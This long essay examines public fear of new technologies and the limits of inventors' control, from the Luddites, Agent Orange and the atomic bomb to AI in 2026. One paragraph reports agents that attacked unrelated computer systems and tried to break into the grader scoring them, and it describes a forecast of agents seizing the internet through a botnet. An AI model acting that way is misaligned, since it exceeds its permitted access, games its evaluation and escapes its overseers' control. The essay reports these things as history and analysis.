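# Public fear of new technologies and the limits of their inventors' control

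## What it means to lose control of a technology

People who invent or build a powerful technology often find that they cannot control how fast it spreads or what others do with it, and the public often becomes afraid when it learns this. Artificial intelligence is a recent example. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI capabilities should grow more slowly. The leaders of three rival companies agreed within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Their companies kept building. On 18 November, Google released its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026), and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published a day later, listed new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

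People tried to restrain new technologies long before AI. Textile workers in England broke machines in 1811, some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb tried to prevent its use in 1945, and biologists in the 1970s held back some of their own gene-splicing experiments while they argued over the dangers. "Losing control" of a technology can mean at least three things. An inventor can lose any say over what others do with an invention. A society can become too dependent on a technology to stop or redirect it. And a machine can act against the wishes of the people who run it.

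### Inventors, societies and machines

In his doctoral thesis, finished in 1943, the American botanist Arthur Galston looked for a way to make soybeans flower earlier, because Illinois farmers were losing crops to the onset of winter. Chou reports in *Arthur William Galston (1920–2008)* that a small dose of a compound called TIBA hastened flowering, while a large dose made the plants shed their leaves and buds and die. Years later, two plant physiologists from Fort Detrick, a US Army research centre in Maryland, told Galston that his thesis had led them to investigate two other chemicals that act on plant hormones. These were the active ingredients of Agent Orange, the herbicide that US aircraft sprayed over Vietnam to strip the enemy of cover and food. Galston campaigned against the spraying. In 1966 he drafted a resolution for a meeting of plant physiologists. The resolution went to President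 Johnson as a petition but failed.

It would be wrong to call Galston the inventor of Agent Orange. Meselson (2017), in *From Charles and Francis Darwin to Richard Nixon*, traces the idea from the Darwins' experiments on how seedlings bend towards light, through the discovery of the hormone responsible, to Ezra Kraus, a Chicago botanist who suggested in 1941 that growth regulators might make good weedkillers. A few days after the United States entered the Second World War, Kraus also suggested spraying them on Japanese rice fields and on forests that hid military depots. Kraus, who has one of the best claims to the idea, got roughly the use he had asked for, twenty years later and in another country. Charles Darwin was long dead and could not have been consulted. When a technology's makers span several generations, it is hard even to assign makers' control, meaning the power of those who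 invent or build a technology to decide its uses, spread and pace.

A company that owns its product has more of this power than a botanist with a thesis, at least over its own work. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off the long first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could set its own pace but not its rivals', and each week of delay used up some of its lead.

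The US government had the authority over Agent Orange that Galston lacked, and its control of the programme first loosened and then tightened. According to Meselson, President Kennedy approved only a "selective and carefully controlled" programme in 1961 and cut a plan to defoliate about 300 miles of roadside to 16. By mid-1964 Washington had given its ambassador and commander in Saigon the power to approve missions. The aircraft eventually sprayed about 26,000 square kilometres, 15 per cent of South Vietnam, and released nearly 80 per cent of the herbicide between 1966 and 1969.

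In the autumn of 1969, Meselson and two colleagues brought President Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, an advance copy of a laboratory study in which one ingredient of Agent Orange had caused malformations and deaths among the young of mice and rats. DuBridge telephoned the deputy secretary of defense while Meselson was still in the office. The two officials agreed on the spot to restrict the chemical, and the White House announced the decision that day. The Pentagon cancelled all use of Agent Orange in Vietnam the following April, and the last crop-destruction flight took place in January 1971, two years before the ceasefire. Galston's part in the science gave him no veto over the use of Agent Orange, but Chou places him at the DuBridge meeting. If that is right, he eventually got a hearing as a citizen who knew the science adviser from Caltech.

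The spraying was easier to give up because the military could carry on much as before without it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to go on destroying crops, but a 1967 study drawing on some 2,400 interviews had already found that the programme had not seriously cut the enemy's food supply.

The motor car is a very different case. If a government banned cars in a suburb where the nearest shop is five miles from the nearest house, it would strand the household and ruin the shop unless it rebuilt the suburb first. Drivers still control their cars, and the car's inventors would presumably approve of the result, but the suburb can no longer do without cars. Governments can still make smaller changes, such as requiring seat belts and limiting exhaust, so this kind of lost control comes in degrees. The historian Thomas Hughes called the growing resistance to change technological momentum. The Collingridge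 dilemma is that a technology is easy to change only before its harms are known. The dilemma largely did not apply to Agent Orange, because officials acted within hours of seeing the evidence, but a suburb full of commuters could not give up cars that quickly.

Whether AI has reached this stage is disputed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Only "infeasible" describes a loss of control, because a society that could stop but prefers not to is still in charge. Two of his reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that it can be built safely, concern whether stopping is desirable, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. His remaining reason, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, does concern feasibility, but it describes a race. Rivals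 could in principle end a race by agreement, however unlikely that looks, whereas an agreement would not end the suburb's dependence on cars, because its shops would still be far from its houses.

The critic Dave Karpf rejects the idea of inevitability. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that emerging technologies follow the money, and that regulation shapes where the money is by rewarding some uses and punishing others. This seems right for a technology that is still emerging, but it becomes less reassuring as more people arrange their work and savings around it.

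In the cases of the herbicide and the car, no machine disobeyed anyone. Agent Orange contained dioxin, a highly toxic impurity left over from manufacture, which caused harm that no commander had ordered. But that harm was an unforeseen side effect, not disobedience, because a herbicide can't select its own targets.

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, choosing the steps as it goes. Amodei describes an incident in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other people to use. A large group of agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the "grader", the system that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, so he has an interest in how the incident is perceived,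 but he also says that similar, less severe incidents happened at Anthropic. The incident counts as a loss of control because the agents did things their operators had not chosen and would have forbidden, whether or not the agents wanted anything in a human sense.

This kind of failure can happen while the other kinds of control remain in place. OpenAI could still decide what to sell, and governments could still decide what to permit. Amodei fears that the failures will merge. He thinks that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents might take over the internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Society would then be unable to switch off a machine that had escaped its operators. This is one person's forecast, and the incident itself was far less serious. The different failures also need different remedies. Better engineering might have kept those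 agents on their task, but it would not have helped Galston, whose compound worked exactly as described.

### Worry, perceived risk, salience and support for regulation

Public fear can also cover several different states of mind. As background to the company heads' change of tone, Berkowitz wrote that data centres were unpopular, that people were "panicked" about doom scenarios, and that legislators had realised they could gain politically by cracking down. He gave no survey figure for any of these claims.

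Worry is a feeling that varies in strength and frequency. Perceived risk is a judgement of how dangerous something is, as distinct from measured or estimated harm. Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. Support for regulation is an opinion about what the government should do.

Suppose a poll respondent called Joan says there is about a one in five chance that AI will cause a disaster with a great many deaths in the next twenty years, which is a very high perceived risk. She says she has never felt anxious about it this month. Asked for the most important problems facing the country, she names rents, hospital waiting lists and food prices. She is sure that the law should require safety tests before companies release new models. A newspaper could accurately describe Joan as expecting catastrophe, as untroubled, as indifferent or as a supporter of regulation,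 depending on which answer it printed.

Her nephew, an illustrator, is nearly her opposite. He lies awake over lost commissions, thinks talk of catastrophe is silly, and would change his vote over AI. But he opposes the safety law because he expects the big companies to write it. Real people share that suspicion. Berkowitz quotes David Sacks, a former Trump official, who warned that the companies' call for a slower pace might be an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage.

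Joan supports AI regulation and her nephew opposes it, but Joan will vote on rents whatever happens to the safety law, so a legislator can ignore her view of AI with little risk of losing her vote. This is why a large majority can support regulation for years without getting it, and why a small group that cares intensely may have influence out of proportion to its size.

### What polls can and cannot show

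Polls are good at measuring levels of opinion. If the true share is near one half, a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people will be within about three percentage points of it 19 times in 20 (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031). The margin for the change between two such polls is √2 times as large, about 4.4 points, so a measured rise in worry from 50 to 53 per cent may be only sampling error. Many people also refuse to answer, and they may differ from those who agree, so the true uncertainty is usually greater than the published margin.

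Polls can also show trends if the wording stays the same. In mid-September 2026, ABC News reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) that concerns about AI evading human control had "intensified in recent days". To check whether that was true of the general public, a pollster would need results from the same question, with the same answer choices, asked before and after those days. "How concerned are you about AI?" and "Are you more concerned or more excited about AI?" are different questions, so a gap between their results may reflect only the wording. The level of concern measured in a poll also depends partly on the question, since a respondent who has never thought about AI will usually still pick an answer.

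A poll cannot establish causes. Suppose the share of people worried about AI had risen from 50 per cent in August 2026 to 60 per cent in October. The company heads' call for a slower pace, news about agents, arguments over data centres and an election campaign all came between those dates. The poll would show the ten-point rise, but not how much each event contributed to it. Comparing people within a single poll does not solve the problem. If those who had read about the agents were more worried, the reading might have caused the worry, or worried people might have gone looking for the news. Interviewing the same people repeatedly can at least show which came first.

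An experiment is a better way to measure how reading about the incident affects people's answers. Researchers choose at random which respondents read about it, then compare the two groups' answers. Because chance alone decided who read the text, a difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the reading. However, this is the effect of one short text on people taking a survey, usually measured minutes later. Months of headlines and conversations at work may have quite different effects.

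A poll also cannot show whether a fear is justified. Before the laboratory study reached the White House, Meselson had seen articles in Saigon newspapers claiming that herbicides were causing birth defects. A survey of those newspapers' readers might have found widespread alarm or none, but neither result would have been evidence of what the chemical does to a foetus. The experiments on mice and rats did provide evidence, though it was imperfect because the chemical may affect people differently.

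### Three questions about control and fear

Memorable stories are a poor guide to how often technologies escape their makers' control, because historians seldom write about inventions that stayed under control. A fair count has to include technologies that governments restricted or redirected and those that their own makers held back, and it has to specify in each case who lost control of what.

Experts have often attributed public fear of new technologies to ignorance. Others point to the nature of the hazard, the way news organisations and campaigners pass on bad news, or the discovery that nobody is in charge. Learning more should calm people if ignorance is the cause of their fear, but it could make them more afraid if the cause is discovering that nobody is in charge.

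Finally, the case of Agent Orange shows why it is hard to tell whether fear changes policy, even when the documents are available. When the study appeared, protest against the war was growing, scientists had been petitioning for years, and the spraying was already controversial. Meselson credits the study with setting off the restrictions, and the telephone call on the same day supports his account. But a single case cannot show whether officials would have acted as quickly on the same findings in mice and rats if there had been no protests.

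## Machine breakers and atomic scientists, 1811–1963

### The Luddites and their terms

The Luddites, whose name now describes anyone who dislikes new technology, attacked a machine that was more than two hundred years old and that many of them used to earn their living. Framework knitters in the English Midlands made stockings on hand-worked frames, which they usually rented. By 1811 some hosiers, the merchants who ran the trade, were using wide frames to make large pieces of cheap material, which workers then cut and sewed into stockings. A good stocking came off the frame in one piece, without seams. Binfield (2004) explains in *Writings of the Luddites* that the knitters objected to these shoddy "cut-ups" and to the hiring of "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. An account from the University of Nottingham adds two complaints unrelated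 to the machine's design: the rent on frames, and employers who paid in goods instead of money.

In February 1811 some knitters broke into workshops and took the jack wires out of wide frames, which disabled the frames without wrecking them. In March they asked for higher wages and an end to cut-ups, and the talks failed. According to Knitting Together, a website on the history of the region's knitting trade, rioters then smashed 63 frames at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, and another 200 across the county in three weeks. By 1812 the total had passed 800.

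In a declaration of 1 January 1812, now in the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, the knitters claimed that a charter of Charles II gave them the right to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. In principle, they threatened only owners who turned out inferior work, paid less than the agreed prices, or paid in anything but coin.

In Yorkshire, workers objected more directly to the machine itself. Croppers trimmed the nap of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, and the new shearing frame required much less skill. In a warning that appears in Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, Luddites gave an owner seven days to remove his machines or lose his factory, and assured him that they did not wish to injure him. Another group of Luddites, led by George Mellor, murdered the mill owner William Horsfall in 1812.

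The government sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham, more than it had ever used against a local disturbance. Early in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, although Lord Byron used his first speech in the House of Lords to plead for the knitters, as the Arnold Local History Group's *The Luddites* recounts. The authorities hanged Mellor and others in January 1813. The government also offered pardons to men who swore loyalty, and it withdrew the wartime trade restrictions that had closed foreign markets to British cloth. Some employers made concessions on wages, and food prices fell. Binfield argues that machinery can't have been the main grievance, because the anger subsided when trade and food prices improved. The hangings weaken this argument, since they may also have helped end the unrest.

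The inventor's control over the stocking frame was hardly at issue, since he had died two centuries earlier. The knitters and the hosiers were fighting over who should set the terms of the machine's use, and Parliament backed the hosiers.

### Threshing machines and the Captain Swing riots

War, hunger and machines coincided in 1811, so it is difficult to say how much the machines contributed to the unrest. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the effect of machines in a larger wave of unrest, the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32, named after the mythical leader whose name was signed on the rioters' threatening letters. The riots included more than 3,000 incidents, many of them arson, across 45 counties.

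Farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing grain, which they did by beating it with flails. One worker could do the work of five with a horse-driven threshing machine, or of ten with a water-driven one. Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added the machines listed in farming surveys of the time, and compared the result with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes where they found no machine and 26.1 per cent in those where the machines had spread.

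That gap alone doesn't prove that the machines caused riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already restless, or something else about a village may have brought both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth got around this problem by using differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers preferred to sow wheat on light soils because wet clay was hard to work. Parishes entirely on heavy clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay. Unrest could not have changed the soil, so if clay affected rioting only through the machines, the difference in rioting between heavy and light soils is due to the machines.

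Light-soil parishes had been no more unruly than the others before 1830, but then they rioted more. The summer of 1830 was wet and the harvest poor, which may have hurt wheat-growing villages in ways unconnected with machines, and their calm in earlier years can't rule that out. Voth and Caprettini test for such effects in their discussion paper *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), an earlier version of the same study. The machines' effect would remain statistically significant unless other effects of soil accounted for about three-quarters of the link between soil and rioting.

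The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The soil comparison implies that each recorded machine led to about 6.5 extra riots, which is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3 riots. But the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement for one. If the same share of machines, about one in nine, was recorded everywhere, each machine led to roughly 0.7 extra riots (6.5 × 36/320 ≈ 0.73).

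The link between threshing machines and riots was about a third as strong near manufacturing towns as in remote parishes. It was stronger where landowners had already enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive, since the soil method doesn't work in the smaller groups. The comparisons still make sense, because a labourer who could move to a mill town or who had a cow had less to fear from a thresher than one who depended entirely on threshing by hand.

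The rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. Soldiers put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out only 19 of them. Voth and Caprettini found in their discussion paper that a parish at an average distance from the machine-breaking took up 42 per cent more labour-saving machinery over the next two decades than a parish where it had happened. The published article omits this result, which again depends on advertisements. A farmer whose neighbours had burned ricks in 1830 had good reason not to advertise that he owned a thresher, so some of the gap may reflect machines that went unadvertised. If the rest is real, farmers' fear slowed the spread of the machines, which Parliament had refused to do.

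### *Frankenstein* and Butler's letter

Between these two waves of machine breaking, Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* (1818). Victor Frankenstein, a student, builds a living creature and runs away from it on the night it wakes. The creature is gentle at first. It learns to speak by listening to a family through a cottage wall, and it turns to murder only after everyone it approaches has driven it off. Victor then agrees to make it a companion, but he tears up the half-finished body because the pair might breed, and the creature kills his friend and his wife in revenge. Victor loses control of his first invention mainly through neglect, though he succeeds in withholding the second.

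In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, sent a Christchurch newspaper a half-joking letter called *Darwin among the Machines*. Butler proposed that machines were evolving much faster than animals, with people as their breeders, and that humans would end up as the machines' domestic animals. He recommended destroying every machine immediately, and added that if this was impossible, people had already lost their freedom. In his account, people grow dependent on machines through a series of sensible improvements, not through the carelessness of a single inventor like Victor Frankenstein.

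### Szilard's attempt to keep a secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had come to England in 1933 to escape Nazi persecution, began to worry about the atomic bomb before anyone knew how to make one. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard realised that if a particle could split an atom and release two more particles, these might split further atoms in a "chain reaction" of enormous power. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists thought that the chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting to make money.

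In January 1939 Szilard, by now in New York, learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. A chain reaction would be possible if each splitting, or fission, released enough neutrons to cause more. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work quiet. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

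On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who was working on the same problem in Paris, to say that he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

The number of neutrons was still unpublished, and Szilard nearly managed to keep it that way. Fermi agreed to hold back the Columbia papers if most of his colleagues wished it. A rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and so did the editor of the *Physical Review*, which published nearly all important American physics papers. Two leading British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but went along. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the full proposal to Paris. Authors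 would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would wait to print them.

The French refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team doubted that every laboratory would keep to such an agreement, especially since the proposal came from refugees with marginal positions at Columbia rather than from Fermi or Bohr. The French might also lose credit and research money if others published first. In addition, a news agency had wrongly reported that the Washington group had found what the French had just announced, so the secret seemed to be out. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The Columbia group gave up on secrecy and published too. The French paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments about uranium, and both governments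 began to support research.

Weart thinks the plan came "within an inch of success". Even if it had succeeded, it might have gained only a few months, because fission had been discovered in Germany and German physicists could count neutrons as well as anyone. Any single laboratory could ruin the plan by publishing, and each had a reason to publish as soon as it expected another to do so.

A second attempt at secrecy succeeded in 1940. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Szilard asked them to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of the department sided with Szilard. German scientists made their own measurements, wrongly decided that carbon was unsuitable, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. The American government had declined to help with secrecy and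 told the physicists to censor themselves. They did so within weeks, while German troops were chasing the French army. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb.

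### Half a million people

Leo Szilard did more than anyone to bring the US government into atomic weapons research. He drafted the letter of August 1939 in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that uranium could be used to make bombs. Szilard feared that Germany would build one and had no money to build one himself, but once the army was paying for the work, it also made the decisions.

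The scale of the project also changed what any individual could do. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project*, found that the American bomb programme employed 125,310 people at its peak in mid-1944. Less than two years earlier, it had existed mainly on paper. Turnover was so high that he estimates about half a million people, or one American in 250, helped to build the bombs. The project cost about $2 billion, slightly less than 1 per cent of American war spending. At the Hanford plutonium plant, a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month, and the project replaced them.

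Physicists were harder to replace than bricklayers, but only one is well known for leaving Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, on grounds of conscience. Joseph Rotblat, a Pole, had joined because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he sailed for England on Christmas Eve. He writes that some of his colleagues stayed to see whether the theory would work, and others because they hoped to save American lives or worried about their careers, but that most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

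Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a more complicated account of Rotblat's departure. Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues that the British pushed him out because the Americans did not trust foreigners in the British team and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality. He also had a wife trapped in Poland. Both this account and the one in which he resigned in protest may be partly true. Either way, the bomb was ready seven months later. Security officers had forbidden Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they could not easily tell whether he was protesting or homesick.

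### Advice before Hiroshima

Germany surrendered in May 1945. On 1 June the Interim Committee, an official body, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Ten days later a group of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory replied.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, since physicists everywhere knew the basic facts and Russia probably had uranium. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. If the United States wanted a treaty to prevent nuclear war, they argued, it should first show the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island, because a surprise attack would make its promises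 hard to trust. If no treaty was possible, they thought the case for using the bomb was weaker still, because its use would start the race early, before the United States had built up a stockpile. This last argument is clever, since it was aimed at readers who had no faith in treaties. But it assumes that Russia would otherwise have hurried less, even though Soviet spies had already been reporting from inside Los Alamos.

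The project's own panel of senior scientists, which included Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, answered that no technical demonstration was likely to make Japan surrender (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* summarises their reply). The government therefore heard two opinions from scientists in 1945 and acted on the one that fitted its plans, rather than overruling the scientists as a group.

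Szilard had been trying to reach the president directly. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, refused to pass on a memorandum from him that spring. On 17 July, the day after the first test explosion, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which Szilard had written. It asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw it before Hiroshima, according to the museum's note on the petition. After the war, officials drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition from the archives, suspects that they used the lists to punish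 people.

Reading the petition might not have changed Truman's mind. The Allies published terms on 26 July, though without details on points such as the emperor's future, and Japan did not accept them. Groves later wrote that Truman's decision amounted to not interfering with existing plans. If Groves was right, this looks a little like technological momentum, with a factory system of half a million people continuing towards its purpose. But Truman could have stopped it with an order, and after the second bomb fell on Nagasaki, he did order that no more be dropped without his permission.

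### International control and the hydrogen bomb

David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, led Oppenheimer and several businessmen and officials in writing the first American plan for controlling the bomb. Their March 1946 report, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), went to a committee chaired by Dean Acheson of the State Department. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes the report's view that nations could not simply outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to catch cheats. A reactor for peaceful power and a reactor for bombs are too much alike. The group proposed that an international body own the uranium mines and dangerous plants, so that any country caught running one would have no innocent explanation.

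Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to earlier presidents, to present the plan. Acheson and Lilienthal had left out punishments so as not to offend the Soviet Union. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, Baruch added them and insisted that no country should be able to veto them in the UN Security Council. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first, when only the United States had any. On 30 December the UN commission approved Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *1946*, reported "a historic agreement". But the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and it was never adopted.

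A softer plan than Baruch's would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, about as long as the Chicago scientists had forecast.

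The United States then had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off the fusion of light atoms and can be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, met to consider it, and all eight present opposed a crash programme. Six wrote that such a bomb should never exist, because its extreme power could make it a weapon of genocide, and that the United States could set an example by holding back. One of the six was Lee DuBridge, who twenty years later helped to restrict Agent Orange. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to ask other nations to join in renouncing it.

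The atomic scientists were again divided, this time over the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, who had backed Szilard's secrecy plan in 1939, campaigned hard for it, as did Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley. On 31 January 1950 Truman met the three officials he had asked for advice and asked whether the Russians could build one. They said yes, and the meeting ended after about seven minutes. Fermi, who had argued against the bomb and lost, went to Los Alamos that summer and helped with the calculations.

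Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb was a more clearly deliberate choice than the decision of 1945. He had a unanimous report from scientists opposing the programme, an alternative to it, and the authority to choose. He may have chosen correctly, since Soviet scientists were already working on their own hydrogen bomb. The United States exploded its first full hydrogen device in 1952. In 1954 the government withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, and the charges against him included his opposition to the bomb.

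### Fallout and the test ban

For most people outside Japan, the bomb had until then been a danger only in some future war. That changed on 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium in the fuel would behave. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands to the east, including Rongelap. American ships evacuated Rongelap's people two days later, after many had begun to suffer burns and sickness, and a large number later developed thyroid tumours. Ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. All 23 crewmen fell ill and one died. Japanese shoppers stopped buying tuna, and more than 30 million people in Japan signed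 petitions against nuclear weapons.

Here the physicists had briefly lost control of the device itself, because it did something they had not predicted. The Atomic Energy Commission made matters worse when its chairman, Lewis Strauss, said that the boat must have been inside the danger zone. Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos ten years earlier and now worked in medical physics in London, did not need anyone's permission to study the bomb. He used Japanese measurements of the ash to work out that most of its energy had come from splitting ordinary uranium, which is why it produced so much radioactive fallout.

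American opinion moved more slowly. Gallup found in 1955 that only 17 per cent of Americans could explain what fallout was. In 1957 about half thought it a real danger, and 63 per cent said that the United States should stop testing hydrogen bombs if every other country did, including the Soviet Union. Only about a fifth had said yes in 1954, when Gallup asked whether the country should stop its tests, but the condition about other countries must explain some of the increase. Americans feared the Soviet Union as well as fallout, and when the Soviet Union announced a halt of its own in 1958, only about three in ten told Gallup that the United States should follow.

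Scientists disagreed in public about how much harm the tests were doing. Teller and Willard Libby, a chemist on the Atomic Energy Commission, said that the dose to an ordinary person was small compared with natural radiation. Linus Pauling, another chemist, said that the tests would cause many thousands of cancers and birth defects, and in 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition against them signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Both claims could be true, because a tiny risk to each person can still mean many deaths among three billion people. Measuring radiation could not settle whether the individual risk or the total number of deaths mattered more.

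In St Louis, a group of scientists and residents measured children's exposure to fallout for themselves. Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance that behaves like calcium. It falls on grass, passes through cows into milk, and settles in children's bones and teeth. From 1958 the group asked parents to send in baby teeth, and eventually collected about 300,000. Children born in 1963 had around 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. The survey measured exposure and not illness, so it could not settle the dispute between Pauling and Teller, but it gave parents a measurement that did not come from the people setting off the bombs.

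The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried in private about how the tests looked to the rest of the world. The pause lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States soon did the same. That October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever made. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought both countries close to war, they tried again to negotiate, and in August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

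Either fear of fallout or the difficulty of verifying a ban could explain why underground tests remained legal. Underground tests release very little fallout, but they were also harder to identify. Inspectors could detect tests in the atmosphere from far away, but they could mistake a small underground explosion for an earthquake, and the Soviet Union would not allow enough inspections on its territory to settle the matter. We therefore can't tell from the treaty's terms how much public fear contributed. President Kennedy's televised speech on the treaty in July 1963 is better evidence. He evidently thought he could persuade people by speaking of children with cancer in their bones and saying that the loss of even one life should concern everyone.

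In early August 1963, letters to Congress ran about 15 to 1 against the test ban treaty, although polls found more Americans for it than against it. Kennedy helped to organise a citizens' campaign for the treaty, and by September a Harris poll put approval at about 80 per cent. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Public fear had helped to make a ban attractive, but the treaty also depended on the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the leaders themselves, and on Kennedy's effort to get its mild supporters to speak up.

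Strontium-90 in milk and baby teeth fell over the following years, although France and China did not sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. Kennedy had promised the generals a vigorous programme of underground tests to win their support, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

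## Why technologies become hard to steer: theories of 1954–1994

Truman could have stopped the atomic bomb with an order in 1945, and Parliament could have taken the knitters' side in 1812. In the second half of the twentieth century, several writers argued that people in such positions have less choice than they seem to, because a technology already under way changes how hard each option is to take. Some blamed the pursuit of efficiency itself, while others pointed to money already spent, established organisations or the advantage of an early lead.

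### Ellul and Winner on autonomous technology

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul went furthest in *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964). His subject was "technique", meaning any method people have worked out rationally to get the most efficient result. The word covers assembly lines, but also advertising campaigns, filing systems and training schedules for runners.

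Ellul thought that once people can measure which of two methods works better, they adopt that one without really choosing it. Each new method also creates problems that require further methods, as fast cars require traffic lights and driving tests, so technique grows without anyone planning the whole. Because the methods depend on one another, it is hard to accept one and refuse the rest. A firm or a country that holds back on moral grounds loses to one that doesn't. He concluded that technique had become autonomous, developing according to its own needs and forcing politics and morality to adapt to it.

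Measurement can settle a choice only after somebody has decided what to measure. A hosier in 1811 who counted stockings made per week would have found the wide frame more efficient, while a knitter who counted how long each stocking lasted would have preferred the old method. Ellul's point about competition is stronger. Joliot's team reasoned similarly in 1939, when it doubted that every other laboratory would keep quiet about fission. But competitors can sometimes agree to stop, as three governments did when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

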